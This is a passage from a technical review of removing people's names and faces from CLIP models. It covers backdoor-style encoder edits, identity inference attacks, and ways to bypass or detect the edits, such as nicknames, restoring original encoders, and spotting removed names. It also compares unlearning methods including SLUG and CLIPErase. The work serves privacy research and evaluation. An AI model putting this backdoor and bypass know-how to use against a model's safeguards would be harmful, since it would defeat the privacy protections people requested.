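The experiments used celebrities from FaceScrub, a collection of photos of 530 actors. None of the chosen celebrities appeared more than 300 times in LAION-400M, the training data of both models. Hintersdorf and colleagues kept only people whom the identity inference attack had found in the unedited model, so the attack's success rate before the edit was 100% by design.

For each person, the attack used 20 photos, the usual threshold of one template, and 1,000 candidate names, including those in FaceScrub. The researchers removed 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 names at once. Each larger group included the smaller ones, so a different choice of people could not explain a change in results. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

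After the edit, the attack's success rate was 0% for both text encoders and every group size, with and without weight regularisation. To check for damage, the researchers used ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photos for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table gives the share of photos that ViT-B/32 classified correctly.

| Names removed | Attack success | Accuracy with regularisation | Accuracy without |
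|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 52.45% | 51.87% |
| 4 | 0% | 52.43% | 51.74% |
| 16 | 0% | 52.46% | 51.85% |
| 64 | 0% | 52.41% | 51.78% |

The unedited model scored about 52.46%. Removing 64 names lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points with regularisation and 0.68 without it. The paper's running text describes both drops as results without regularisation, but its detailed results show that the smaller drop came from the runs with regularisation. On ViT-L/14, accuracy after removing 64 names was 65.53% with regularisation and 65.20% without.

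Removing one name lowers accuracy about as much as removing 64, so the small loss seems to come from the fine-tuning itself. A company could therefore collect many requests and handle them in one run. Regularisation protects accuracy without letting the attack succeed, so there is little reason to leave it out when editing a text encoder.

The embeddings of 10,000 ordinary captions had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the originals, or an angle of less than about 8 degrees. Even small shifts can change an answer, so results on tasks are more informative. With 64 names removed, accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original on four other collections covering everyday objects, scenes and flowers.

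Accuracy at naming the celebrities in FaceScrub fell more, from 53.98% to 52.71%. Hintersdorf and colleagues don't state whether this test included the people they had removed. If it covered all 530 celebrities, removing 64 should have lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points or more, because the model could no longer name any of them. The fall of only 1.3 points suggests that the test left those 64 out and that the edit caused slight collateral forgetting, making CLIP a little worse at naming other people.

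The attack's failure is better evidence here than usual, because the same attack found all of these people before the edit. However, the attack uses the exact names that served as triggers in training. A rate of 0% therefore confirms that the backdoor works in all 21 templates and that the name no longer leads to the face when somebody uses this text encoder.

The image encoder is unchanged, so it gives Nora's photos the same embeddings as before. Someone who still has the original text encoder can combine it with the company's image encoder and match her photo to her name. This is easy for the models in these experiments because their original encoders are public. Editing the text encoder alone protects her better when the company trained its own CLIP model and never released the unedited version.

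The edited encoder may also reveal who asked for removal, like a name filter that a company distributes with its model. Anyone with the encoder could embed "a photo of X" for a million names and look for those that nearly coincide with "a photo of human". Removed names would probably stand out, since their captions have a similarity above 0.99 with the neutral versions, while CLIP normally gives even an unfamiliar name a distinct embedding. The search would not reveal the people's faces.

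### Image generators that use the edited encoder

Companies also use CLIP's text encoder in other systems. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, the ViT-L/14 text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. A second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those embeddings, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. The second network receives the prompt only through the text encoder, so editing the encoder should change the picture.

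Hintersdorf and colleagues tried this with Joe Biden, Adam Sandler and Arnold Schwarzenegger. They edited the encoder separately for each man, redirecting his name to "person", and left the rest of the generator unchanged. They then generated realistic portraits of him from five random seeds with both the original and the edited encoder. All three men were clearly recognisable in the original pictures. With the edited encoder, their faces changed so much that the researchers could no longer identify them, although poses and backgrounds mostly stayed similar. A prompt for a portrait of a "person" produced nearly the same pictures with either encoder.

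This evidence is encouraging but thin. It consists of 15 portraits from a single prompt template, which the researchers judged by eye without a face-recognition program. The men are also among the most photographed people in the world, which makes the change easy to see, but the result may not hold for someone with few pictures online.

The trial does show that a system can use the edited encoder without being retrained. A company that runs a search engine and an image generator on the same text encoder can edit it once and install the new version in both. Struppek and colleagues had found the same with their attack. They put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an existing image search tool, and the tool returned pictures close to the targets they had chosen.

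The part of Stable Diffusion that draws the pictures still contains whatever it learned about the three men. It no longer receives the embedding that leads to their faces, but a user who runs the model on their own computer can restore the original text encoder and probably generate the faces again. The protection is stronger on a company's servers, where users can't replace parts of the system.

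The effect of removing a name from a text encoder also depends on which text encoders the generator uses. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that an edited CLIP text encoder carries over to other generators only if they rely on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, according to *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), so a name removed from one of them may still influence the image through the other two.

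Researchers are still developing such edits, mostly to remove artistic styles, objects and nudity. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) changed only the first processing block of the CLIP text encoder, and the edited encoder also worked in the newer generator Flux without further training. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended text-encoder editing to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a text encoder called T5 as well as CLIP. Neither result shows how well the newer methods would remove a person.

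### Nicknames and other limits

The edit has no formal guarantee, and further training might undo it. Hintersdorf and colleagues also expect it to fail when somebody refers to the person in another way, though they did not test this. The training redirects only one name, so "Arnold Schwarzenegger" sets off the backdoor but "Terminator", one of his film roles, does not. If CLIP has learned to link his face with the role, a tester could still match his photo to "Terminator" and then find his name with a web search. Struppek and colleagues had described a similar gap in their attempt to remove nudity, where a prompt about taking a shower might still produce nude images without using any of the removed words.

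In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a celebrity from an image generator also stops it from drawing them when the prompt refers to them indirectly. They chose 15 celebrities and had a language model list other ways to refer to each one, such as Kelly Kapoor, a role played by the actress Mindy Kaling. To remove the celebrities, they used an existing method, ESD-x, which edits the image-generating network but not the text encoder. A vision-language model then judged whether the generated pictures showed the right person. When the prompt contained the celebrity's name, ESD-x cut the share of pictures that did from 90.9% to 1.8%. When the prompt used an indirect reference, the share fell only from 17.9% to 10.8%.

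The indirect references were much weaker than the names before the edit, but they kept most of their effect after it. The figures may differ for a backdoor in a text encoder, but there is little reason to expect them to be better, because that training also uses only the name.

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that redirecting a whole region of the embedding space around the name might also cover the nicknames. Xue and colleagues' measurements give reason to doubt this. In CLIP's embedding space, the distance from "dog" to "cat" is 0.42, while the distance from "dog" to "guide dog" is 0.54, so a region around "dog" large enough to include guide dogs would also include cats. Similarly, a region around a person's name large enough to include the nicknames could also include other people.

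Xue and colleagues instead trained on a list of indirect references and a list of similar people whom the generator should still be able to draw. Recognition from indirect references not used in training fell to 1.3%. The generator still drew the similar people correctly in 87.0% of cases, compared with 93.2% before the edit and 68.4% after ESD-x.

A company could adapt this to the text encoder by using "N. Whitfield", a maiden name and common misspellings as additional triggers. It wouldn't need separate triggers for capitalized versions, because CLIP's text encoder converts its input to lower case. The experiments with 64 names suggest that the extra triggers would reduce accuracy only slightly. To protect other people called Whitfield, the company could add captions about them to the ordinary captions. But it can list only the names it knows, and it would have to ask a private person for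 hers. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect that editing the image encoder avoids this problem, because the person's face would then trigger the backdoor whatever name somebody tries.

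## Removing a face from the image encoder

Hintersdorf and colleagues remove a face from CLIP by fine-tuning the image encoder until it gives any photo of the person the embedding of an average face. This changes the part of CLIP that systems such as LLaVA use, which editing the text encoder does not. But a face is harder to use than a name as the trigger for the changed embedding, and in the largest experiment the fine-tuned encoder could tell almost no celebrities apart.

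### The procedure with photos

The edit needs about 30 photos of the person because a face looks different depending on angle, lighting and age, whereas a name is usually spelled the same way.

1. With the unedited encoder, embed the photos of everyone in FaceScrub and average the results. This average is the neutral target.
2. Draw 128 ordinary photos from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes.
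3. Draw another 128 and paste the person's face into each at a random position, after varying its rotation and colours.
4. Train the student to match the teacher on the ordinary photos and to produce the neutral target for the photos with the pasted face. The loss is the one for text encoders, with α = 0.8 and with β = 0.005 for vision transformers or 0.01 for a ResNet-50.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 steps.

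The neutral target is the same for every photo, whatever else is in the picture, while the targets for captions keep the rest of the sentence. If the training works as intended, a photo of Nora on a boat gets the embedding of an average face, so a search for boats may no longer find it. A group photo that includes her could become just as hard to find.

Each additional face adds about 1.55 seconds to the run, compared with 0.07 seconds for a name, so removing 64 faces still takes only minutes.

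### Results on three image encoders

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested two vision transformers and a ResNet-50, repeating each experiment ten times. As with names, they removed only people whom the identity inference attack had found in the unedited model. They then ran the attack with photos they had not used for the removal, so memorising particular pictures would not be enough to defeat it. The table shows the attack's success rate and the accuracy on ImageNet-V2, both with weight regularisation.

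| People removed | ViT-B/32: attack | Accuracy | ViT-B/16: attack | Accuracy | ResNet-50: attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 48.45% | 0% | 57.02% | 0% | 49.07% |
| 2 | 0% | 48.43% | 0% | 56.97% | 15.00% | 48.64% |
| 4 | 2.50% | 48.27% | 0% | 57.08% | 30.00% | 48.64% |
| 16 | 10.63% | 48.14% | 8.13% | 57.24% | 38.13% | 48.56% |
| 64 | 11.56% | 47.73% | 6.41% | 56.64% | 50.31% | 46.93% |

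On ViT-B/32, the 2.5% for four people is one success in 40 attempts, because the attack targeted four people in each of ten runs. When the edit was meant to remove 64 people, the attack still found about seven of them in an average run on ViT-B/32 and about 32, or half, on the ResNet-50.

Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that the ResNet-50 is too small for the task, since its image encoder has 38 million weights and the vision transformers have 86 to 88 million. They may be right, but they also trained it with a learning rate ten times lower, and OpenAI had pretrained it on different data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

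The ResNet-50 also shows that a face can be close to the neutral target and still be recognisable, so a company shouldn't accept high similarity as proof of removal. After 64 removals, the removed faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the target on the ResNet-50 and 0.88 on ViT-B/32, yet the attack succeeded about four times as often on the ResNet-50.

Removing 64 faces lowered the ViT-B/32's ImageNet-V2 score by 4.73 percentage points from about 52.46%, while removing 64 names lowered it by 0.05. Removing one face lowered it by about four points, so most of the general damage comes with the first request, as it does with names. Unlike with names, handling many requests together makes the attack succeed more often.

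Regularisation creates a trade-off for faces that did not exist for names. Redirecting many different views of a face seems to require larger weight changes than regularisation readily allows. With 64 people removed from ViT-B/32, regularisation raised accuracy from 46.54% to 47.73% and the attack's success rate from 9.53% to 11.56%, equivalent to about one more person out of the 64. On the ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 0.44 points and the attack's success rate by 3.59. These increases in attack success are smaller than the usual variation between runs, but the attack succeeded at least as often with regularisation for every model and group size. When only one person was removed, the attack failed with and without regularisation, so a company handling a single request gains accuracy with no measured increase in attack success.

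### The loss of other people's faces

A much larger failure does not show up in ImageNet accuracy, because no ImageNet category requires telling one person from another. After removing 64 faces from ViT-B/32, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested it on five other datasets.

| Collection | What the model has to recognise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of objects and animals | 88.67% | 74.93% |
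| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of objects, animals and people | 68.73% | 43.99% |
| SUN397 | 397 kinds of scenes | 64.97% | 61.84% |
| Flowers-102 | 102 kinds of flowers | 65.91% | 59.77% |
| FaceScrub | names of celebrities | 53.98% | 0.24% |

Random guessing among FaceScrub's 530 actors would be right about 0.19% of the time, so the edited model is practically guessing. If it had forgotten only the 64 people on the list, and each had a similar number of photos, accuracy could have fallen by at most about 12 points, but it fell by almost 54. The model has lost its general ability to name people from their faces, including hundreds who were not on the list.

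The paper's summary describes the drop in performance as slight, but its discussion suggests that the encoder's limited capacity leads it to unlearn faces in general. The drop on CIFAR-100 is also large and has nothing to do with privacy, possibly because CIFAR's images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The ordinary photos used in training were much sharper, so they may have done little to preserve the embeddings of such blurry images.

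An encoder that can't tell faces apart defeats the attack for everybody, so a low success rate doesn't show that the edit affected only the people it targeted. Some of the remaining successes may also be accidental. If nearly every face gets the same embedding, each template produces the same name for nearly everyone, and the person who has that name counts as identified.

Hintersdorf and colleagues report accuracy on FaceScrub only after removing 64 people. Removing one person may do less harm to the recognition of other faces, but the early drop in ImageNet accuracy is a reason to check.

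### Why one face is hard to separate from the others

Hintersdorf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how close together face embeddings lie, which makes it harder to move one person's embeddings without also moving other people's. In a two-dimensional map of the unedited encoder's embeddings, faces formed a region apart from other photos. The average cosine similarity between two face photos in FaceScrub was 0.48, compared with 0.30 between two captions with names inserted.

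The neutral target lies in the same crowded region. If embeddings of length 1 have an average pairwise similarity of s, their average similarity to the direction of their mean is about √s. For s = 0.48 this is 0.69, so a typical face is fairly close to the average face before any training.

The difference between 0.48 and 0.30 may come partly from the variety of the captions, however. FaceScrub consists entirely of faces, while the captions came from MS-COCO and described all kinds of scenes. Captions that differed only in the name would have been a fairer comparison.

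The training examples could also explain this. Every photo with a pasted face has the neutral target, and the ordinary photos have no pasted faces. The encoder can therefore reach a low loss by mapping any prominent face to the target, without learning whose face it is. MS-COCO does contain people, but many are small or turned away, so the ordinary photos penalise this shortcut only weakly.

An obvious remedy would be to paste other people's faces into some of the ordinary photos and train the student to keep the teacher's embeddings for those edited photos. Hintersdorf and colleagues didn't test this. It would require photos of people who haven't asked to be removed, although public celebrity photo collections could supply them.

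### How to notice the failure

A company can detect this failure with a control group. Before the edit, it chooses perhaps 100 people outside the removal list whom the model can identify. The group should include people who resemble the removed people in age, sex and apparent origin, because their embeddings are probably nearest. After the edit, the company runs the identity inference attack on both the removed people and the control group. If the edit succeeded, the attack fails for the removed people and still works for nearly everyone in the control group. The ViT-B/32 with 64 removals would very probably fail this test.

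The company can also compare the embeddings of the control group's faces with each other. If their average similarity rises from 0.48 towards 1, the encoder is losing its ability to tell different people apart. This check doesn't use names, so it also works for private people whom the attack could not identify in the first place.

### Editing both encoders

Hintersdorf and colleagues also edited both encoders of the same CLIP model, which they describe as more effective. The attack's success rate was 0% for every group size. They conclude that one encoder can compensate when removal fails on the other.

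But editing the text encoder alone had already produced 0% for every group size. Editing both encoders would have given the same result even if the image encoder edit had done nothing, so that result does not show whether the edit removed the faces from the image encoder.

Testing the extra protection requires bypassing the edited names. One way is to combine the edited image encoder with the original text encoder, which the experiments on the image encoder alone already cover. In those experiments, the attack found 11.56% of 64 people on ViT-B/32. Another way is to use nicknames and film roles, which Hintersdorf and colleagues did not try.

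Editing both encoders can still make sense, because one edit may work even if someone gets around the other. But editing the image encoder damages it, and Hintersdorf and colleagues say this seems to set the upper limit on how useful the combined model can be. If the goal is only to stop CLIP from matching a particular name, editing the text encoder alone does far less damage.

### Newer work on face-recognition encoders

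Later research shows that removing some people's faces doesn't have to destroy recognition of everyone else, but much of it concerns dedicated face-recognition encoders. These have no text encoder and no names, and recognise people by giving photos of the same person similar embeddings.

Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, removed ten people by pushing the embeddings of each person's photos apart instead of redirecting them to a shared target. For each photo, the more aggressive version of the method finds the most similar other photo of the same person and lowers the similarity between the two until it reaches −0.2. Zakharov tested the method by using new photos of the removed people to search a collection. Mean average precision, which is high when a person's other photos fill the top of the results, fell from 88.7% to 16.0%. On two tests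 with other people, it fell by less than two points.

However, the top search result still showed the same person 66% of the time, or 56% after Zakharov added 75,000 unrelated images to the collection. Near-duplicate photos explain part of this, but one correct match can be enough to identify somebody. The study also tested older methods that train the encoder on wrong labels. One cut the accuracy of labelling removed people by identity from 98% to 0%, but search precision hardly changed, at 87.7%. Measuring only label accuracy can therefore suggest that a person has been completely removed when their photos still match each other.

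Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, removed 1,000 people at once, none of whom had been in the encoder's training data. Before this edit, the encoder still matched 91% of pairs of photos showing the same person, at a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Retraining without someone's photos would therefore not stop such an encoder from recognising them. The same may be true of CLIP's image encoder, although a CLIP model retrained without Nora's captions would have no name to attach to her face.

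During the removal, Öztürk and colleagues kept training on photos of 100,000 other people. With Zakharov's more aggressive method, the match rate between new photos of the removed people fell to 12.8%, while the rate for a control group of 1,000 people fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. The control group's loss was larger in a harder test, which searched for each person among more than 50,000 others. Correct identification there fell from 74.4% to 64.9%. *CURE* (2025), which removes people without identity labels, did much worse in the same comparison. Correct identification of the people it should have kept fell from 90.2% to 13.7%.

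Öztürk and colleagues also developed a method that gives every photo its own target, nearly at right angles to all the others. On the largest vision transformer, photos used in the removal no longer matched each other, but 9.6% of the pairs of new photos matched. The control group's match rate barely changed. Averaging the embeddings of several photos of a removed person partly restored recognition. On the smaller network used for the main experiments, the share of new photos that matched rose from about 1% with single photos to 27% with the average. Tests of an edited CLIP model should therefore include averaged embeddings as well as single photos.

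### Newer work on CLIP's image encoder

In *IREU*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) edited CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder inside a program that generates new portraits from a photo. They first tried training the encoder to push the person's whole embedding away from its original value while leaving other faces alone. After they had removed five people this way, a face-recognition program measured an average similarity of only 0.01 between portraits of everyone else and the original photos, so including other faces in the training was not enough to protect them.

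Shi and colleagues' better method finds the 40% of embedding entries that change most when the face in the person's photo is replaced with someone else's, then trains the encoder to shift only those entries. With five people removed, similarity was 0.53 for everyone else and 0.15 for portraits made from new photos of the removed people. This is the most encouraging result for CLIP, and it required only one photo per person. But they tested what a generator draws, not whether CLIP can still match the photos to a name, and they removed at most five people.

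*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) unlinked Elon Musk from his name by editing a single layer of the image encoder, with only slight effects on the model's recognition of other people. For CLIP, *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) adapted the idea of pushing embeddings apart, while training the model to keep its original probabilities for all the remaining categories. It tested this on ImageNet's categories, so its value for removing one face among many is unknown. For generative models, *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists six recent methods that fine-tune only the vision encoder. Its own comparison used three celebrities to forget and seven to keep, a small control group for detecting the kind of loss that FaceScrub revealed.

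The choice of target also matters. Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, redirected face embeddings in Arc2Face, a program that draws a face from an embedding. For each of 30 people, Tok chose the target from the three most similar other people in the collection. A recognition program still identified the original person in 52% of the pictures when the target was the most similar of the three, but in none when it was the least similar. Recognition of the people to be kept was the same on average. The most similar targets had an average similarity of 0.87 with the person to be removed, so high that some may have been the same celebrity under another label, which would exaggerate the effect.

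If a distant target is a real person, the edited model can substitute that person for the one removed. In Tok's experiment, 710 of 720 pictures made with the least similar target matched the target. In CLIP, the same choice could give Nora's face a stranger's name. Using an average face avoids matching her to one particular stranger, but a company still has to check which names the edited model ranks first for her photos.

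## Other ways to break the link between name and face in CLIP

The backdoor method redirects a name or a face to an embedding chosen in advance. Most other methods for CLIP train the model on photos of the person, labeled with the name, to make the photo and name embeddings less similar, without choosing a target for either. This risks harming the model's recognition of other people, because their names and faces depend on the same weights. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, cite these shared weights as the reason targeted removal remains difficult.

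### Gradient ascent and repair training

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent on the forget set moves them along the gradient instead:

θ ← θ + η · ∇L(θ; F)

Here θ stands for the weights, F for the forget set, L for the loss and η for the step size. Each step makes CLIP slightly worse at matching Nora's photos to captions that contain her name.

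This formula includes nothing to protect other people and no stopping condition. With CLIP's contrastive loss, the procedure also speeds up as the link weakens. If the model gives the right caption a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the scaled similarity is p − 1. The size of the slope is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the push is about a hundred times as strong once the model has lost the link, which is when the procedure should stop.

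Gradient ascent can destroy most of a model's accuracy on the categories it was meant to keep. In *CLIPErase*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used it to remove object categories from CLIP. Accuracy on the removed categories of CIFAR-100 fell from 86% to 4%, but accuracy on the remaining ones also fell, from 73% to 5%. A company can avoid this by taking smaller steps or stopping early, but it then has to find the right stopping point for each person.

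Fine-tuning on the retain set can also repair the model after forgetting. A variant alternates between the two aims using one loss, which it raises on the forget set and lowers on the retain set. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) adds a third stage after forgetting and repair, which combines the weights of several versions of the model to recover abilities that the repair data do not cover.

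### Editing only the most relevant weights

Two methods developed for other models try to limit the damage by changing fewer weights. SalUn (saliency unlearning), by Fan and colleagues, computes the gradient of the forget loss and fine-tunes only the weights where it is largest. For classifiers, it trains the model on random wrong labels for the forget set.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), by Foster and colleagues, does not use fine-tuning. It estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set.

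Both methods can select weights throughout the network. SalUn selects weights without checking whether those that matter for Nora's photos matter just as much for everyone else's.

### SLUG changes one layer

*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, ICML 2025) does check. Its method, SLUG, computes the gradients once and uses them to change a single layer, one of the hundreds of blocks of weights in CLIP.

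The forget loss measures how far apart each photo and its own caption are:

L_forget = (1/|F|) Σ_{i in F} [1 − cos(v_i, t_i)]

Here v_i is the embedding of photo i and t_i is the embedding of its caption. Raising this loss moves each photo's embedding away from its caption's without acting directly on mismatched pairs. The retain loss is CLIP's usual contrastive loss on other image-caption pairs. Cai, Tan and Asif found that using the contrastive loss for forgetting as well made the removal ineffective.

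They then compute two numbers for each layer l, whose weights are θ_l:

importance(l) = ‖∇_l L_forget‖ / ‖θ_l‖

alignment(l) = cos(∇_l L_forget, ∇_l L_retain)

Importance is the size of the forget gradient relative to the size of the layer's weights. When it is high, a proportionally small change to the layer strongly affects the person's pairs. Alignment indicates whether the same change would hurt other pairs. A small step of size λ along the forget gradient changes the retain loss by about λ times the dot product of the forget and retain gradients. When alignment is zero, the gradients are at right angles and this first-order effect on other pairs disappears.

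The best layer would have the highest importance and the lowest alignment, but usually no layer has both. SLUG therefore keeps the layers on the Pareto front, which are those that no other layer beats on both measures. Suppose layer A has importance 0.9 and alignment 0.40, layer B has 0.7 and 0.05, and layer C has 0.5 and 0.20. B beats C on both, so C drops out. A and B stay because A matters more for the person being removed, while changing B puts other people at less risk.

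For each remaining layer, SLUG moves the weights in a straight line along the forget gradient and searches for the right distance:

1. Try a small step, such as 0.1, and test the model on a few images.
2. If the model still recognises the person, double the step. Suppose recognition reaches zero at 0.8 but not at 0.4.
3. Try the midpoint, 0.6. If the model still recognises the person, continue between 0.6 and 0.8; otherwise continue between 0.4 and 0.6.
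4. After ten trials, keep the step with the lowest recognition of the person. If several are equal, keep the one with the highest accuracy on everything else.

SLUG then uses the layer that gives the best result by the same rule. Testing one step on 2,500 images took 6.6 seconds, so the search takes about a minute per layer. Anyone reimplementing SLUG should check the sign of the update, because the paper's formula subtracts the forget gradient, which would bring photo and name closer together under the loss as printed.

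### SLUG's results on CLIP

Cai, Tan and Asif removed five people, one at a time, from a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. They measured how often the model ranked the right name first, and how often in the top five, for photos of the removed person. They also tested it on ImageNet and on 100 celebrities from CelebA who appear often in LAION-400M. The table gives averages in percent, with separate results for each learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) where they tried two.

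| Method | Learning rate | Person named first | Person in first five | ImageNet | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 73.05 | 92.22 | 60.12 | 61.38 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | 10⁻⁶ | 66.08 | 90.10 | 60.36 | 60.70 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | 10⁻⁷ | 70.50 | 92.22 | 60.26 | 61.35 |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.88 | 24.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00 | 4.91 | 60.03 | 53.86 |
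| Ascent, then repair | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 55.52 | 25.71 |
| Ascent, then repair | 10⁻⁷ | 2.67 | 15.89 | 60.13 | 55.22 |
| SalUn | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 55.45 | 26.11 |
| SalUn | 10⁻⁷ | 3.33 | 15.69 | 60.26 | 55.81 |
| SSD | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 51.84 | 35.96 |
| SLUG | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 59.96 | 58.32 |

Fine-tuning on other data alone hardly removes the person. Gradient ascent removes them at either learning rate, but even the lower one reduces the score on celebrities by 7.5 points, while the ImageNet score stays almost unchanged.

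Repair training mainly restores what is in its data. The retain set was a general sample of about 7,900 image-caption pairs from LAION-400M. At the higher learning rate, repair raised ImageNet accuracy by almost 20 points but celebrity accuracy by less than one point. At the lower rate, it also undid part of the removal: the correct name was among the top five answers for 16% of the photos, up from 5%.

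SalUn's results nearly match those of ascent followed by repair, so restricting the changes to salient weights made little difference here. SSD removed the person completely but lost 25 points on the other celebrities.

SLUG's 0% is less impressive than it looks, because its search is designed to increase the step until recognition reaches zero. SLUG stands out for how little else it damaged, losing 0.16 points on ImageNet and 3.06 on celebrities. If the removed person was among the 100 celebrities and had an average number of photos, their own removal explains about 0.7 of the 3.06 points, and the rest is collateral forgetting. The comparison slightly favours SLUG, because Cai, Tan and Asif chose its step size using 5% of the test images.

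Pushing embeddings apart has a side effect, visible in the column for the first five answers. If the model chose among the 100 celebrities' names, a random ranking would put the right one in the first five about 5% of the time. SLUG's rate of 0% is lower than that, so the model ranks the person's name unusually low for their own photos. An observer who compared full rankings might notice this and learn who had asked for removal.

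Cai, Tan and Asif also tested other ways of choosing what to change, again using a single gradient and removing the same number of people.

| What the edit changes | Person in first five | ImageNet | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen by importance and alignment | 0.00 | 59.96 | 58.32 |
| One layer, chosen by importance only | 0.00 | 21.04 | 42.00 |
| One layer, chosen by alignment only | 5.56 | 31.08 | 54.16 |
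| One layer, chosen at random | 6.91 | 33.38 | 52.90 |
| Every layer on the Pareto front | 0.00 | 59.92 | 51.64 |
| All layers | 0.00 | 59.70 | 53.74 |
| Salient weights across the network | 11.33 | 48.23 | 37.38 |

Choosing a layer by importance alone did more damage than choosing one at random, probably because a layer that is important for recognizing one face is also important for many other things. Changing all layers kept ImageNet accuracy almost as high as SLUG did, so editing a single layer isn't necessary to protect general ability. Choosing the layer carefully mainly helps the model keep recognizing other people's faces, which it did 4.6 points better than when all layers were changed.

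Changing one layer can break the link even if the link isn't stored there. Every photo passes through the layers in turn, so a change in one can disrupt information that the others still carry. The layer that SLUG changes also depends on the model. To remove Elon Musk, it changed a layer of the image encoder in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, but in a CLIP model with 1.1 billion weights it changed a layer of the text encoder, which systems such as LLaVA don't use.

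To remove several people, SLUG uses the unedited model to compute a gradient for each person, then changes at most one layer per person. Cai, Tan and Asif removed up to six people this way. They show that the similarity between those people's photos and names fell, but give no accuracy figures for the combined edits.

Without a chosen target, it is also hard to predict what the model will associate with a removed name. Applying SLUG to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 made prompts for Elon Musk produce pictures of electronic circuits. Removing "avocado chair" from Stable Diffusion also impaired its pictures of ordinary avocados and chairs.

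### SLUG's trial on LLaVA

LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder to process images, so changing one layer of that encoder can also stop LLaVA-1.5 from naming someone. Cai, Tan and Asif tested this on the seven-billion-parameter version. They chose ten celebrities, removed each from a fresh copy of the model, and asked that copy to name the person in 100 photos of the removed celebrity.

Before the edits, LLaVA named 99.5% of the photos correctly. Afterwards, it named an average of 2.8% correctly, ranging from 0% for Tom Cruise, Barack Obama and Bruce Lee to 7% for Mark Zuckerberg. The paper calls this measure forget accuracy. Its printed formula gives the share of images misidentified, but the test description and the results make clear that the reported percentages count correct names.

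The edits did more harm than the 0.16-point loss on ImageNet suggests. The table compares the original LLaVA with the average of the ten edited models on tests of general ability.

| Test | Original | Average after removal |
|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 1481.21 | 1295.78 |
| MME, cognition | 323.57 | 312.68 |
| GQA, questions about images | 61.28 | 60.24 |
| MMBench, mixed questions | 62.97% | 59.95% |

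The perception score fell by about an eighth on average. Removing Lady Gaga lowered it by a fifth, to 1178. One of the ten tasks that make up this score is recognising celebrities, so some of the loss may come from the model forgetting people other than the one removed. The paper gives only total scores and shows a few examples in which LLaVA still names other celebrities. It doesn't report how often the edited models named them correctly, which is what a company would most need to know.

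### CLIPErase and MultiDelete

CLIPErase trains both encoders over many steps, with a separate part of the loss for each aim:

L = L_retain + 3 · L_forget + 3 · L_consistency

- **Forgetting.** L_forget is the average similarity between the images and captions in the forget set. Lowering it drives matching pairs towards zero or negative similarity.
- **Retention.** L_retain is CLIP's contrastive loss on the retain set, which keeps the other images matched to their captions.
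- **Consistency.** L_consistency measures how far the edited model's probabilities on the retain set have moved from the original model's.

On CIFAR-100, the forgetting part alone reduced accuracy on the removed category from 86.08% to 18.57%, and on the others from 72.85% to 64.12%. With the retention part added, accuracy was 9.40% on the removed category and 73.14% on the others. With all three parts, it was 0% and 90.80%.

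The last figure is 18 points higher than in the unedited model. The retention part trains CLIP on the same categories that the test uses, which can raise accuracy without preserving anything else. Why the consistency part should cause the jump is harder to explain, because it is meant to keep the model close to one that scored 72.85%. Yang and colleagues do not explain this. Accuracy did not rise on Flickr30K, a collection of photos with full captions. The right photo came first for 3.37% of the captions about the removed concept, down from 28.61%, and for 17.71% of the others, down from 22.76%.

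CLIPErase, which removed objects rather than people, weakened the link between "apple" and the fruit, but Stable Diffusion could still draw Apple's products. Because the training uses images as well as words, it might similarly separate the name "Nora Whitfield" from one woman's face and leave it attached to the faces of other people who share it.

In *MultiDelete for Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Cheng and Amiri (2023) instead train the model until it represents the image-caption pairs in the forget set like mismatched pairs. They create the mismatched pairs by randomly combining images and captions from the retain set. Two other terms in the loss preserve what the model has learned about images and text separately, and about the matching pairs it should keep.

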